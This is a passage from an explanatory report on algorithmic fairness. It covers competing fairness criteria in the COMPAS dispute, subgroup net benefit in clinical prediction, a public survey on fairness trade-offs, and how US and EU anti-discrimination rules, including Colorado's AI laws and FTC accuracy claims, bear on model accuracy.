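A model can have the right label and enough data but still be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent how the outcome depends on the features. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, is below 13 grams per decilitre in men or 12 in women. Suppose a hospital tests 500 men and 500 women using a model that can apply only one cut-off to everyone.

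| Haemoglobin | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12 | 50, all anaemic | 50, all anaemic |
| 12 to 13 | 50, all anaemic | 200, none anaemic |
| 13 or above | 400, none anaemic | 250, none anaemic |

The most accurate single cut-off is 12, which gives an overall accuracy of 95%. It finds every anaemic woman but only half the anaemic men. Using a separate cut-off for each sex finds every anaemic person with no false alarms. Real diagnoses are less clear-cut, but the same reasoning applied to the colorectal cancer model that let the effect of family history differ by race.

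The extra flexibility requires developers to estimate more numbers from each group's records. If a group is small, a separate rule may fit chance patterns and do worse on new patients. Methods based on decision trees can find some of these differences automatically, and Smith and colleagues recommend them for property assessment. Cook County adopted one in 2019 as part of a wider reform and has since reduced taxes for owners of the cheapest 70% of homes by more than $1 billion, although the new model may not account for the whole reduction.

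### Choosing among equally accurate models

Emily Black and colleagues, cited by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, argue that almost every prediction problem has several models with about the same accuracy, which researchers call model multiplicity. These models can make their mistakes on different people, so one may be fairer than another.

| | Model 1: group A | Model 1: group B | Model 2: group A | Model 2: group B |
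|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 45 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total errors | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Both models make 40 errors on 200 patients, so both are 80% accurate. Model 1 finds 90% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B, while model 2 finds 80% in each. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either. If the hospital already used a third model that made 50 errors and had a large gap in detection rates between the groups, switching to model 2 would improve both accuracy and fairness. Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a duty to search for such alternatives.

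Choosing between equally accurate models can still hurt someone. Moving from model 1 to model 2 prevents ten errors in group B but adds ten in group A. Models with similar accuracy can also make very different kinds of errors. In the COMPAS experiment with equalised odds, accuracy in predicting rearrest fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%, and the gap in false positive rates shrank from 16.6 percentage points to 4.8. But the model with equalised odds missed 261 people who were rearrested, up from 151, and raised 39 false alarms, down from 141.

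Multiplicity doesn't guarantee a fair model at every level of accuracy. In the demographic parity experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the models approached parity. How much developers can improve fairness depends on the problem and on how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

Searching through many models also creates a risk of picking one that looks fair only by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true detection rate of 85% for sick patients in one group and 75% in the other, and a hospital tests each model on a different sample with 50 sick patients per group. About five of the models would show no gap at all by chance. If a developer chose one of those, the ten-point gap would probably return in new patients, so the chosen model needs a further test on records not used in the search.

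## Which fairness criterion should be chosen?

Developers who want a fairer model have to decide which differences between groups count as unfair. The impossibility theorems show that several fairness criteria can't all hold when base rates differ, but mathematics can't settle which one to drop. That is a moral question, which the 2016 dispute over COMPAS brought to public attention.

### What each side counted

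COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The figures in the table are calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested | 51.4% | 39.4% |
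| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Not rearrested, among those rated low risk | 65.0% | 71.2% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the fourth and fifth rows. Northpointe, the tool's vendor, answered that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica replied that this standard suits the tool's customers, mainly judges, but looks very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge knows the score and wants to know what the defendant will do, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway.

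The data error that Barenstein found affects the two arguments differently. ProPublica had kept too many people who were rearrested. This doesn't change a rate calculated only among people who weren't rearrested, but it made higher-risk ratings look more reliable than they were. With Barenstein's rearrest rates of 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the same error rates, about 55% of the higher-risk ratings would be right for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. These figures are still fairly close, so Northpointe's defence still holds, but the higher-risk ratings would be wrong about half the time.

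### People, coins and rooms

The best argument for calibration within groups is that it prevents a hidden double standard. If a score of 7 meant a 40% risk for Black defendants and a 60% risk for white ones, a judge who detained everyone with a 7 would be jailing Black defendants at a lower risk than white ones.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that, of eleven statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness. In Hedden's example, everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes at random into room A or room B. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

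| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads missed | 10% | 40% |
| Correct, among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 | 8 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems don't apply. Yet the predictions violate every criterion except calibration. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, because nobody in either room was treated unfairly.

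*People are not coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that these criteria aren't necessary for every system but argues that they are still relevant, and perhaps necessary, for some of the most widely used ones. One difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a COMPAS score reflects what happened to other people who gave similar answers.

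Hedden also concedes that rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land. The example depends on there being few people in each room. If thousands of people went into each room at random, the rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins and nearly the same error rates. A gap as large as the one in Broward County needs some other explanation, although the cause may lie outside the algorithm. Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness, but they could still be evidence of it.

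### How little calibration asks

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, training without a fairness constraint makes a score roughly calibrated for each group. Requiring calibration will therefore often leave the model unchanged. Liu et al. also prove that as such a score approaches the best possible one, it violates equalised odds and demographic parity more strongly.

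Whether a score is calibrated also depends on which groups the developer checks. If 400 people, 100 in each of four groups, are all given a 50% chance of reoffending, the score could be exactly right for women, men, Black people and white people but wrong by 20 percentage points for each of the four groups. This would happen if 30% of Black women and 30% of white men reoffended, along with 70% of Black men and 70% of white women. Checking combinations of traits helps until the groups become too small to measure. Only a perfect score could be calibrated for every possible group, because one possible group is everyone who will reoffend, and each of them would need a score of 100%.

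Biased records are another problem for calibration. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) describes a 1976 US Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state pointed to higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan answered that reckless young men ended up in the arrest statistics, while their female counterparts were "chivalrously escorted home". A score calibrated to those arrests would have repeated the officers' leniency towards women.

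In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that calibration is even necessary, arguing that people don't consider an ordinary hiring decision unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. This argument may hold when an employer makes a rough judgement about a candidate, but it is less persuasive when a court reads a number as a probability. Calibration seems a sensible minimum for that use, though it leaves the choice of fairness criterion largely open.

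### Why error rates depend on other people's risk

The case for equal error rates is that people who behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. Two defendants who will both stay out of trouble, for example, should have the same chance of being wrongly jailed, whatever their race. Calibration does not guarantee that these chances are equal.

The main objection is that a group's error rate also depends on people whose treatment is not in question. For a calibrated score with threshold t, the expected false positive rate is

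(sum of 1 − s over group members who score above t) / (sum of 1 − s over all group members).

A group's false positive rate is calculated over all its defendants who do not reoffend, including people so far below the risk threshold that no reasonable rule would flag them. If the police arrested about 1,640 more Black people in Broward County who would not reoffend, and COMPAS rated them all low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 44.8% to 23.5%, the same as for white defendants. Every existing defendant's rating would stay the same, and the only change for Black residents would be more arrests.

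Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the rate averages over people far from the margin, which is the point where the decision could have gone either way. In Hedden's example, most people in room A have coins whose flips are easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin with a chance of heads close to 0.5. The same rule therefore makes twice as many mistakes in room B.

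Hellman accepts that unequal error rates don't amount to unfairness but defends them as a warning sign. Hellman argues that calibration is about what a judge should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does, and therefore compares the rates of false positives and misses within each group. In a hypothetical medical test, a positive result is right about three-quarters of the time for two groups, the Greens and the Blues. But the test wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and misses 9% of sick ones, whereas the figures for Blues are 8% and 58%. COMPAS has a milder version of this pattern. Its false positive rate is 1.6 times its miss rate for Black defendants and half its miss rate for white defendants.

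Hellman thinks such a difference suggests that the data may contain bias or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. But a difference can also arise when nothing is wrong, as in Hedden's example, where the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Among the Greens and Blues, it could arise simply because 66% of Greens are sick, compared with 38% of Blues. A false alarm does little harm if developers respond by investigating the labels and features, but more if they force the rates to match, which can mean levelling down. Hellman would rather make the model more accurate, if necessary by using race to decide which features to count. Unstable housing, for example, may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

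Even a city that wants to protect innocent people has to decide how to count them, as Amsterdam's choice of criterion showed.

### When equal shares make sense

Biased labels can't distort demographic parity, because it is computed without the recorded outcomes. Its critics tend to overlook this advantage over calibration and equal error rates, which both assume those outcomes are correct.

A broader argument for parity rests on the causes of group differences. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) contrasts two views. The first holds that differences in risk or ability reflect talent, effort and choice, so a model may reproduce them. The second holds that they reflect unequal schools, biased employers and heavier policing, so developers should correct them. Rahman and colleagues associate the first view, and the idea of infra-marginality, with conservative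 politics, but they also note that infra-marginality began as a technical point. That point holds regardless of politics. For example, the extra arrests in Broward County would lower the false positive rate no matter why the groups' risks differed.

The usual objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. How serious this is depends on whether injustice has distorted the records or changed the outcomes themselves. Parity may help decisions match who is actually ill if doctors have failed to record illness in one group. But if pollution has made that group sicker, parity in a screening programme takes tests away from the people the pollution harmed. A lender or employer using doubtful records to allocate a benefit therefore has a better reason to use parity than a hospital looking for tumours.

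Hedden mentions a variant that accounts for base rates by dividing the number of people flagged by the number who have the outcome. By this measure, COMPAS rated 114 Black defendants higher risk for every 100 Black defendants who were rearrested, and 88 white defendants for every 100 white defendants who were rearrested. But calculating this ratio requires recorded outcomes, so the variant loses the advantage of not relying on labels.

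Rahman and colleagues leave the choice to the people affected by a system, who assign weights to eight fairness measures and to accuracy. They then train a model to match those weights. This makes disagreements visible, but someone still has to set the weights. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that policy documents give little direction on how to choose between competing kinds of unfairness.

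### Judging decisions by their results

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) criticise three popular definitions of fairness. They argue that ignoring protected traits or equalising error rates can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions. They often prefer to treat people who pose similar risks alike, using a threshold that reflects the benefits and drawbacks of the decision.

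This approach is based directly on what happens to people. The diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues shows its appeal, because equalizing miss rates would have harmed some patients in both groups. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) proves more generally that statistical criteria are theoretically disconnected from fairness defined by people's welfare. But it also identifies conditions under which equal error rates coincide with one welfare standard, envy freeness, which broadly means that nobody would prefer someone else's treatment.

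Adding up a policy's benefits and harms can obscure who is harmed. Preventing crimes does little to compensate a defendant jailed by mistake, and the rule with the best total may make most of these mistakes about one group. In medicine, the same patient usually receives both the benefit and the harm of a test, so adding them up is easier to defend.

One response to this problem is to give priority to the worst-off group by choosing the policy that leaves that group in the best position. Applied strictly, this rule would justify a large loss to everyone else for a tiny gain to the worst-off. It also requires a way to identify who is worst off.

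### Subgroup net benefit

Net benefit, which Khor and colleagues used to compare their cancer models, already combines the benefits and harms of a prediction. Its formula weights false positives by the odds of the threshold:

net benefit = [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)] / N.

Ordinary net benefit is misleading for comparisons between groups. If a hospital treats nobody, it is zero in every group, even though the group with more illness suffers more from the neglect. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the share of the group that would stay healthy anyway:

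subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit.

Here π is the group's base rate, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in a patient who would otherwise have the outcome. A group scores 1 if nobody falls ill or gets needless treatment, and 0 if everybody falls ill and nobody gets treatment.

In the hospital example, with a threshold of 25% and a treatment that prevents half the harm, the model raises group A's health from 0.65 to 0.767 and group B's from 0.80 to 0.847, shrinking the gap from 0.15 to 0.08. The model is unfair to B under equal opportunity because it misses a larger share of B's sick patients, but its subgroup net benefit is greater for A, the sicker group. Lowering A's true positive rate to 60% would satisfy equal opportunity but widen the health gap to 0.115.

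Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their first model predicted the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes for 477,558 people aged 40 to 70. Those with a risk above 15% would be offered a lifestyle programme, which the researchers assumed would prevent 58% of cases. The figures are per 10,000 people.

| | Nobody treated | Model with ethnicity | Gain |
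|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

After subtracting the harm of needless referrals, the gain for Asian participants is worth as much as preventing diabetes in 55 of every 10,000. Every group benefited, and the gap between white and Asian participants narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the minority groups, and its benefit to Asian participants was 32 per 10,000 lower (95% interval 16 to 49).

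Sending a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap by 25, but did so by harming both groups. The model's gains depend on the assumed treatment effect, so if the programme worked half as well for Asian participants, their gain at the same threshold would be half as large.

The second model chose people for lung cancer scans when their six-year risk was above 1.5%, and the scans were assumed to reduce deaths from the disease by 20%. It added 5.0 per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth of participants and much less in the other fifths, and the gap between the highest and lowest fifths fell from 42 to 38. With no limit on scans, there was no trade-off because the best policy for each group was also the best overall.

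Limiting the number of scans creates a conflict between helping the most deprived and maximizing total benefit. When only 3% of people could have a scan, the policy that did most for the most deprived fifth gave that group 4.2 more units of benefit per 10,000 people than the policy with the highest total, but lowered the overall average by 0.8. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the overall differences very small, but the average makes the loss to everyone else look smaller than it is because it includes the most deprived group's gain. If the fifths are equal in size, everyone else together lost about two units of benefit for each unit that the most deprived gained. Whether that exchange is acceptable depends on whether one gives priority to the worst-off or to total health. Paying for more scans would ease the conflict.

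For medical decisions, subgroup net benefit seems more useful than a comparison of error rates, because it distinguishes helping a sicker group from merely closing a gap in error rates. It still relies on correct labels and a defensible threshold. It would be harder to use in court, where people disagree about how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime.

### What people say they want

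Since these choices rest on values, researchers have asked the public about them. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States, recruited online between April and August 2025. Each person read about one use of AI: prison sentencing, mortgages, hiring or health insurance. About half then answered questions that set fairness against other goals.

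The survey described bias as favouring brunettes so that existing stereotypes wouldn't affect the answers. Participants read that the AI couldn't completely stop favouring brunettes and still give correct results. For insurance, the scale ran from "The AI strongly favors brunettes; otherwise, it provides the correct insurance premiums" to an AI that didn't favour brunettes but set "highly incorrect" premiums. Between 97 and 99 people answered for each use of AI.

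| | Strong bias, correct results | Moderate bias, slightly incorrect | Slight bias, moderately incorrect | No bias, highly incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 45% | 35% | 9% | 10% |
| Mortgage | 43% | 32% | 8% | 16% |
| Insurance | 45% | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| Hiring | 37% | 31% | 13% | 18% |

In all four uses, survey respondents chose strong bias with no inaccuracy more often than any other option, but never by a majority. In hiring, that option's lead narrowly missed the survey's threshold for statistical significance. But the answers didn't differ significantly between the four uses (P = 0.70), so this isn't good evidence that people think differently about hiring.

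People sometimes chose fairness over privacy. When removing bias meant that an employer might learn of an applicant's criminal record, 76% chose the fairer options. When it would reveal that a prison inmate was wealthy, 63% did. For mortgages and insurance, small majorities preferred privacy.

The wording probably made bias easier to accept. Brunettes have no history as an oppressed or a dominant group, and "favouring" them sounds milder than penalising everyone else, although the effect can be the same. One respondent wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group". Bosri and colleagues acknowledge that a different framing might have produced different answers. The choices were also more extreme than most real ones. Someone who rejects "highly incorrect" prison sentences might readily give up one percentage point of accuracy, which is closer to the loss in many benchmark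 tests.

The survey answers also don't favour any of the criteria in the COMPAS dispute. The bias described in the survey was a preference for people with a certain hair colour even when they were a bad risk, which would usually violate both calibration and equal error rates. Many respondents also refused to separate accuracy from fairness and described inaccurate results as unfair in themselves.

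Surveys can show which sacrifices people would tolerate and whether officials' priorities match the public's, but not whether arrest records are biased. A majority's willingness to accept bias also doesn't make it fair to the people who bear it. Researchers could get more useful answers by describing errors as numbers of people. For example, they could ask whether a hospital should miss 90 more sick patients in group A or raise 463 more false alarms in group B. They could also tell some respondents which group they belong to.

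## Do anti-discrimination rules force less accurate predictions?

The main EU and US rules on biased algorithms don't set a fairness criterion whose effect on accuracy researchers could measure. Most require an assessment, a reasonable effort or a disclosure. The US government nevertheless argues that state anti-discrimination law can push companies into making their models give false answers.

### Treatment and impact

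US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, and a claimant has to prove intent. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason, whatever the motive. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

Disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both disadvantaged Black applicants. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

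Unequal results alone don't decide a disparate-impact case under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

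Suppose an employer uses the hospital's scores to predict which applicants will do well in a job. Hiring everyone above 0.5 would take 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The most direct way to remove this disparate impact would be to use separate thresholds, with some random selection, to make the shares equal. But two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which confirmed liability for disparate impact, also explicitly bans employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

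Reweighting and constrained training are harder to classify because they can use group membership only during training and then apply the same rule to every applicant. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, reweighting a hiring model to narrow a racial gap could be illegal even if the finished model doesn't take race as an input.

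### An alternative that works as well

The third step creates what lawyers call a duty to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the claimant must prove that the alternative is available, has less impact and serves the employer's purpose equally well. If the employer's purpose is accurate prediction, the current model has an error rate e and a gap d between the groups' selection rates, and the alternative has e′ and d′, it qualifies only if

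e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

On this reading the duty can't reduce accuracy, but it could still matter. The two models in the earlier example make 40 errors each. If each group has 100 people, the first model selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, while the second selects 50% of both. An employer using the first would have to switch if a claimant proved that the second was available.

It is not fully settled whether an alternative must be "equally effective". The Office of Legal Counsel adds those words in brackets to its account of the statute, but in a 2015 housing case the Supreme Court described an alternative that has less impact and "serves the entity's legitimate needs". A model that is one percentage point less accurate might still serve those needs, so a court using this looser test could require a small loss of accuracy.

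Effectiveness also depends on the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. A healthcare programme that replaced predicted cost with predicted illness would get worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. A court would have to decide whether the programme's purpose was to find expensive patients or ill ones before it could call the alternative equally effective.

A company has to compare results by group to find such an alternative, and it may worry that acting on the comparison is itself discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose such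 a claim. But New Haven acted after people had taken the exam. Choosing between two equally accurate models before anyone applies takes nothing from an identifiable candidate, although the Office of Legal Counsel's focus on motive leaves some doubt about whether even that is lawful.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | Main requirement | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate impact | Justify practices with unequal results and adopt less discriminatory alternatives | Justification |
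| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Examine data for bias and take appropriate measures against it | Assessment and effort |
| US health rule under Section 1557 | Identify tools that use traits such as race and reduce the risk of discrimination | Reasonable effort |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess its risks | Effort and assessment |
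| Colorado's 2026 law | Give notices, keep records, correct data and offer human review | Disclosure and procedure |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and medicine as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article sets a maximum gap between groups or a minimum accuracy.

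Developers can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity. The AI Act allows it when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias in a high-risk system and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. Developers must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

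The 2024 US health rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare. It covers "patient care decision support tools", from neural networks to paper formulas. Since May 2025, it has required healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. It doesn't require them to remove the input. Because the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs rather than its errors, it would cover the breast cancer model that includes race but not the version without race, which underestimates risk for Black women. The rule's general ban on discrimination still applies to both models.

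### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, the first broad state law on high-risk AI, never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the federal government joined the case on 24 April (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law, and the judge suspended the case deadlines, according to Cole's *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On 14 May the governor signed a law replacing it.

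From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. An organisation that uses an automated tool in these decisions has to tell people. If the tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the tool's role. That person can then ask to correct wrong personal data and request a review by a trained human who doesn't "default to the system output". The organisation has to offer the review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

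These duties would not apply to most of the systems described so far. Policing and bail are not on the list, and the law largely exempts healthcare providers in Colorado and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

The start date is still uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, notes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that in October the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. Draft rules published that month kept the January date, but the attorney general's office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that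 such a promise doesn't bind the office.

### Federal orders since 2025

President Trump has issued three executive orders that bear on bias mitigation, none of which sets a statistical test for a model. Order 14281, of April 2025, directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Order 14319, of July 2025, concerns what the administration calls "woke AI" and bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Order 14365, of December 2025, targets state AI laws.

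Agencies have followed the first order closely. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In April 2026, the federal consumer finance regulator issued a rule stating that the main law against credit discrimination covers only intentional discrimination. In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, announced that it would stop bringing any disparate-impact claims.

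These changes affect what agencies enforce more than what the law requires. In an opinion of 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the commission's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. But the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

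The administration's main argument is that disparate-impact liability gives companies an incentive to balance their results by race. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* maintains that companies can feel safe only if they do this, because almost any practice affects some groups more than others and the business-necessity defence often gives little protection. The FTC's evidence is mainly judges' opinions and legal commentary, including a law professor's unclaimed offer of $10,000 to charity for an example of a job qualification with no disparate impact. This supports the claim that almost all practices produce disparities, but it doesn't show how often companies respond by changing their decisions, or how much accuracy they lose.

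### Can a state law make a model lie?

Order 14365 told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". In July, the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), open for comment until the end of that month. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that customers expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the system towards another goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with state law. On this reasoning, federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception.

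The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it argued in a press release "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" (FTC, 2026). The law that replaced it doesn't satisfy the agency either, because a developer might still be liable for discrimination caused by a customer's use of its product. A cautious developer might then adjust the model to make its results more equal.

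The claim is partly right. When base rates differ, demographic parity usually does make predictions less accurate. Some corrections also produce wrong numbers. For example, reweighting gave high scorers in the hospital's two groups different risks, although they were equally likely to be sick. A customer who bought that model as a risk calculator without being told about the reweighting could reasonably feel misled. Similarly, some language models generated text denying real differences after being instructed to avoid bias.

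But changing a threshold doesn't make a score false. If a bank lends to people with a default risk of up to 10% instead of stopping at 8%, its risk estimates stay the same. Only its decision changes, and a decision can be unwise or unfair but not false.

Several critics reject the assumption that the original output is the truthful one. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that addressing bias always makes a system less accurate. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the technology law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them. The healthcare cost tool supports both arguments, since changing its label made it better at finding sick people. This reply applies only where the label is wrong, so it doesn't help a company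 that adjusts predictions of a correctly recorded outcome.

Other replies concern the FTC's powers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the agency can't override state laws that Congress has left in place, and that deciding which outputs are accurate enough would be a judgement based on viewpoint and would violate free speech (EFF, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute is more sympathetic. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree that state laws raise free speech problems, but they too question the role of federal regulators in deciding what is accurate.

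Under the FTC's own proposal, a company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing, prominently and repeatedly, that its system puts another goal ahead of the customer's. A state law would therefore force deception only if it required companies to hide the change, and Colorado's new law requires more disclosure. Arnold & Porter caution that it is unclear whether a general statement about complying with discrimination law would be enough, and that the FTC could argue that a state law obstructs federal policy even without a direct conflict.

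The text of the Colorado law gives the federal claim little support. It sets no limit on differences between groups, and its right to correct data expressly excludes "opinions, predictions, scores". A rejected applicant can make a company fix a wrong address, but not raise a credit score. The remaining pressure comes from ordinary discrimination law, which applied to companies before either AI law. The 2026 law also protects developers from liability under that law when a customer uses their product in a way they didn't intend or advertise.

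The Justice Department had a stronger case against the 2024 law, because that law did require companies to take care to prevent unequal results. The law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* reports the government's argument that developers could do this only by using race and sex when building models. Developers do need group data to find a disparity, but not always to fix one, as the switch from predicting cost to predicting illness showed.

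### Has anyone measured the cost?

The American rule closest to a fairness criterion is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, which were still in effect in June 2026. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's. The rule is demographic parity with a wide tolerance, so the loss of accuracy from following it is easy to calculate.

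The employer using the hospital's scores selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so B's selection rate is 40% of A's. Rejecting 250 of A's high scorers would lower A's rate to 25% and raise the ratio to 80% with the smallest loss of accuracy. Each rejection adds 0.2 expected errors, so accuracy would fall from 79.5% to 77.0%. Equal selection rates would lower it to 76.5%.

However, the law does not require that loss of 2.5 percentage points. If the ratio falls below four-fifths, the employer only has to justify the test, and can then keep using it unless a claimant proves that a suitable alternative exists. Rejecting 250 people because they belong to group A would also be disparate treatment. The figure is better understood as the accuracy a company would lose through the racial balancing that the FTC fears, if it chose to risk a disparate-treatment lawsuit to avoid a disparate-impact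 one.

No published study appears to have compared a model's accuracy before and after an organisation complied with any of these rules. Such a comparison was impossible for Colorado's 2024 law because its requirements never took effect. Crenshaw complains that the state hasn't even estimated what its new rules would cost businesses.

From 2027, researchers could compare a lender's decisions in Colorado with its decisions in neighbouring states. The law doesn't require lenders to change their models, so any effect on accuracy would probably come from corrected data, which should improve it, or from human reviewers overruling the model, which could improve or reduce it. The annual reports the attorney general must publish from January 2028 won't show this effect, because they will cover enforcement actions and the chances companies got to fix violations, not prediction errors.
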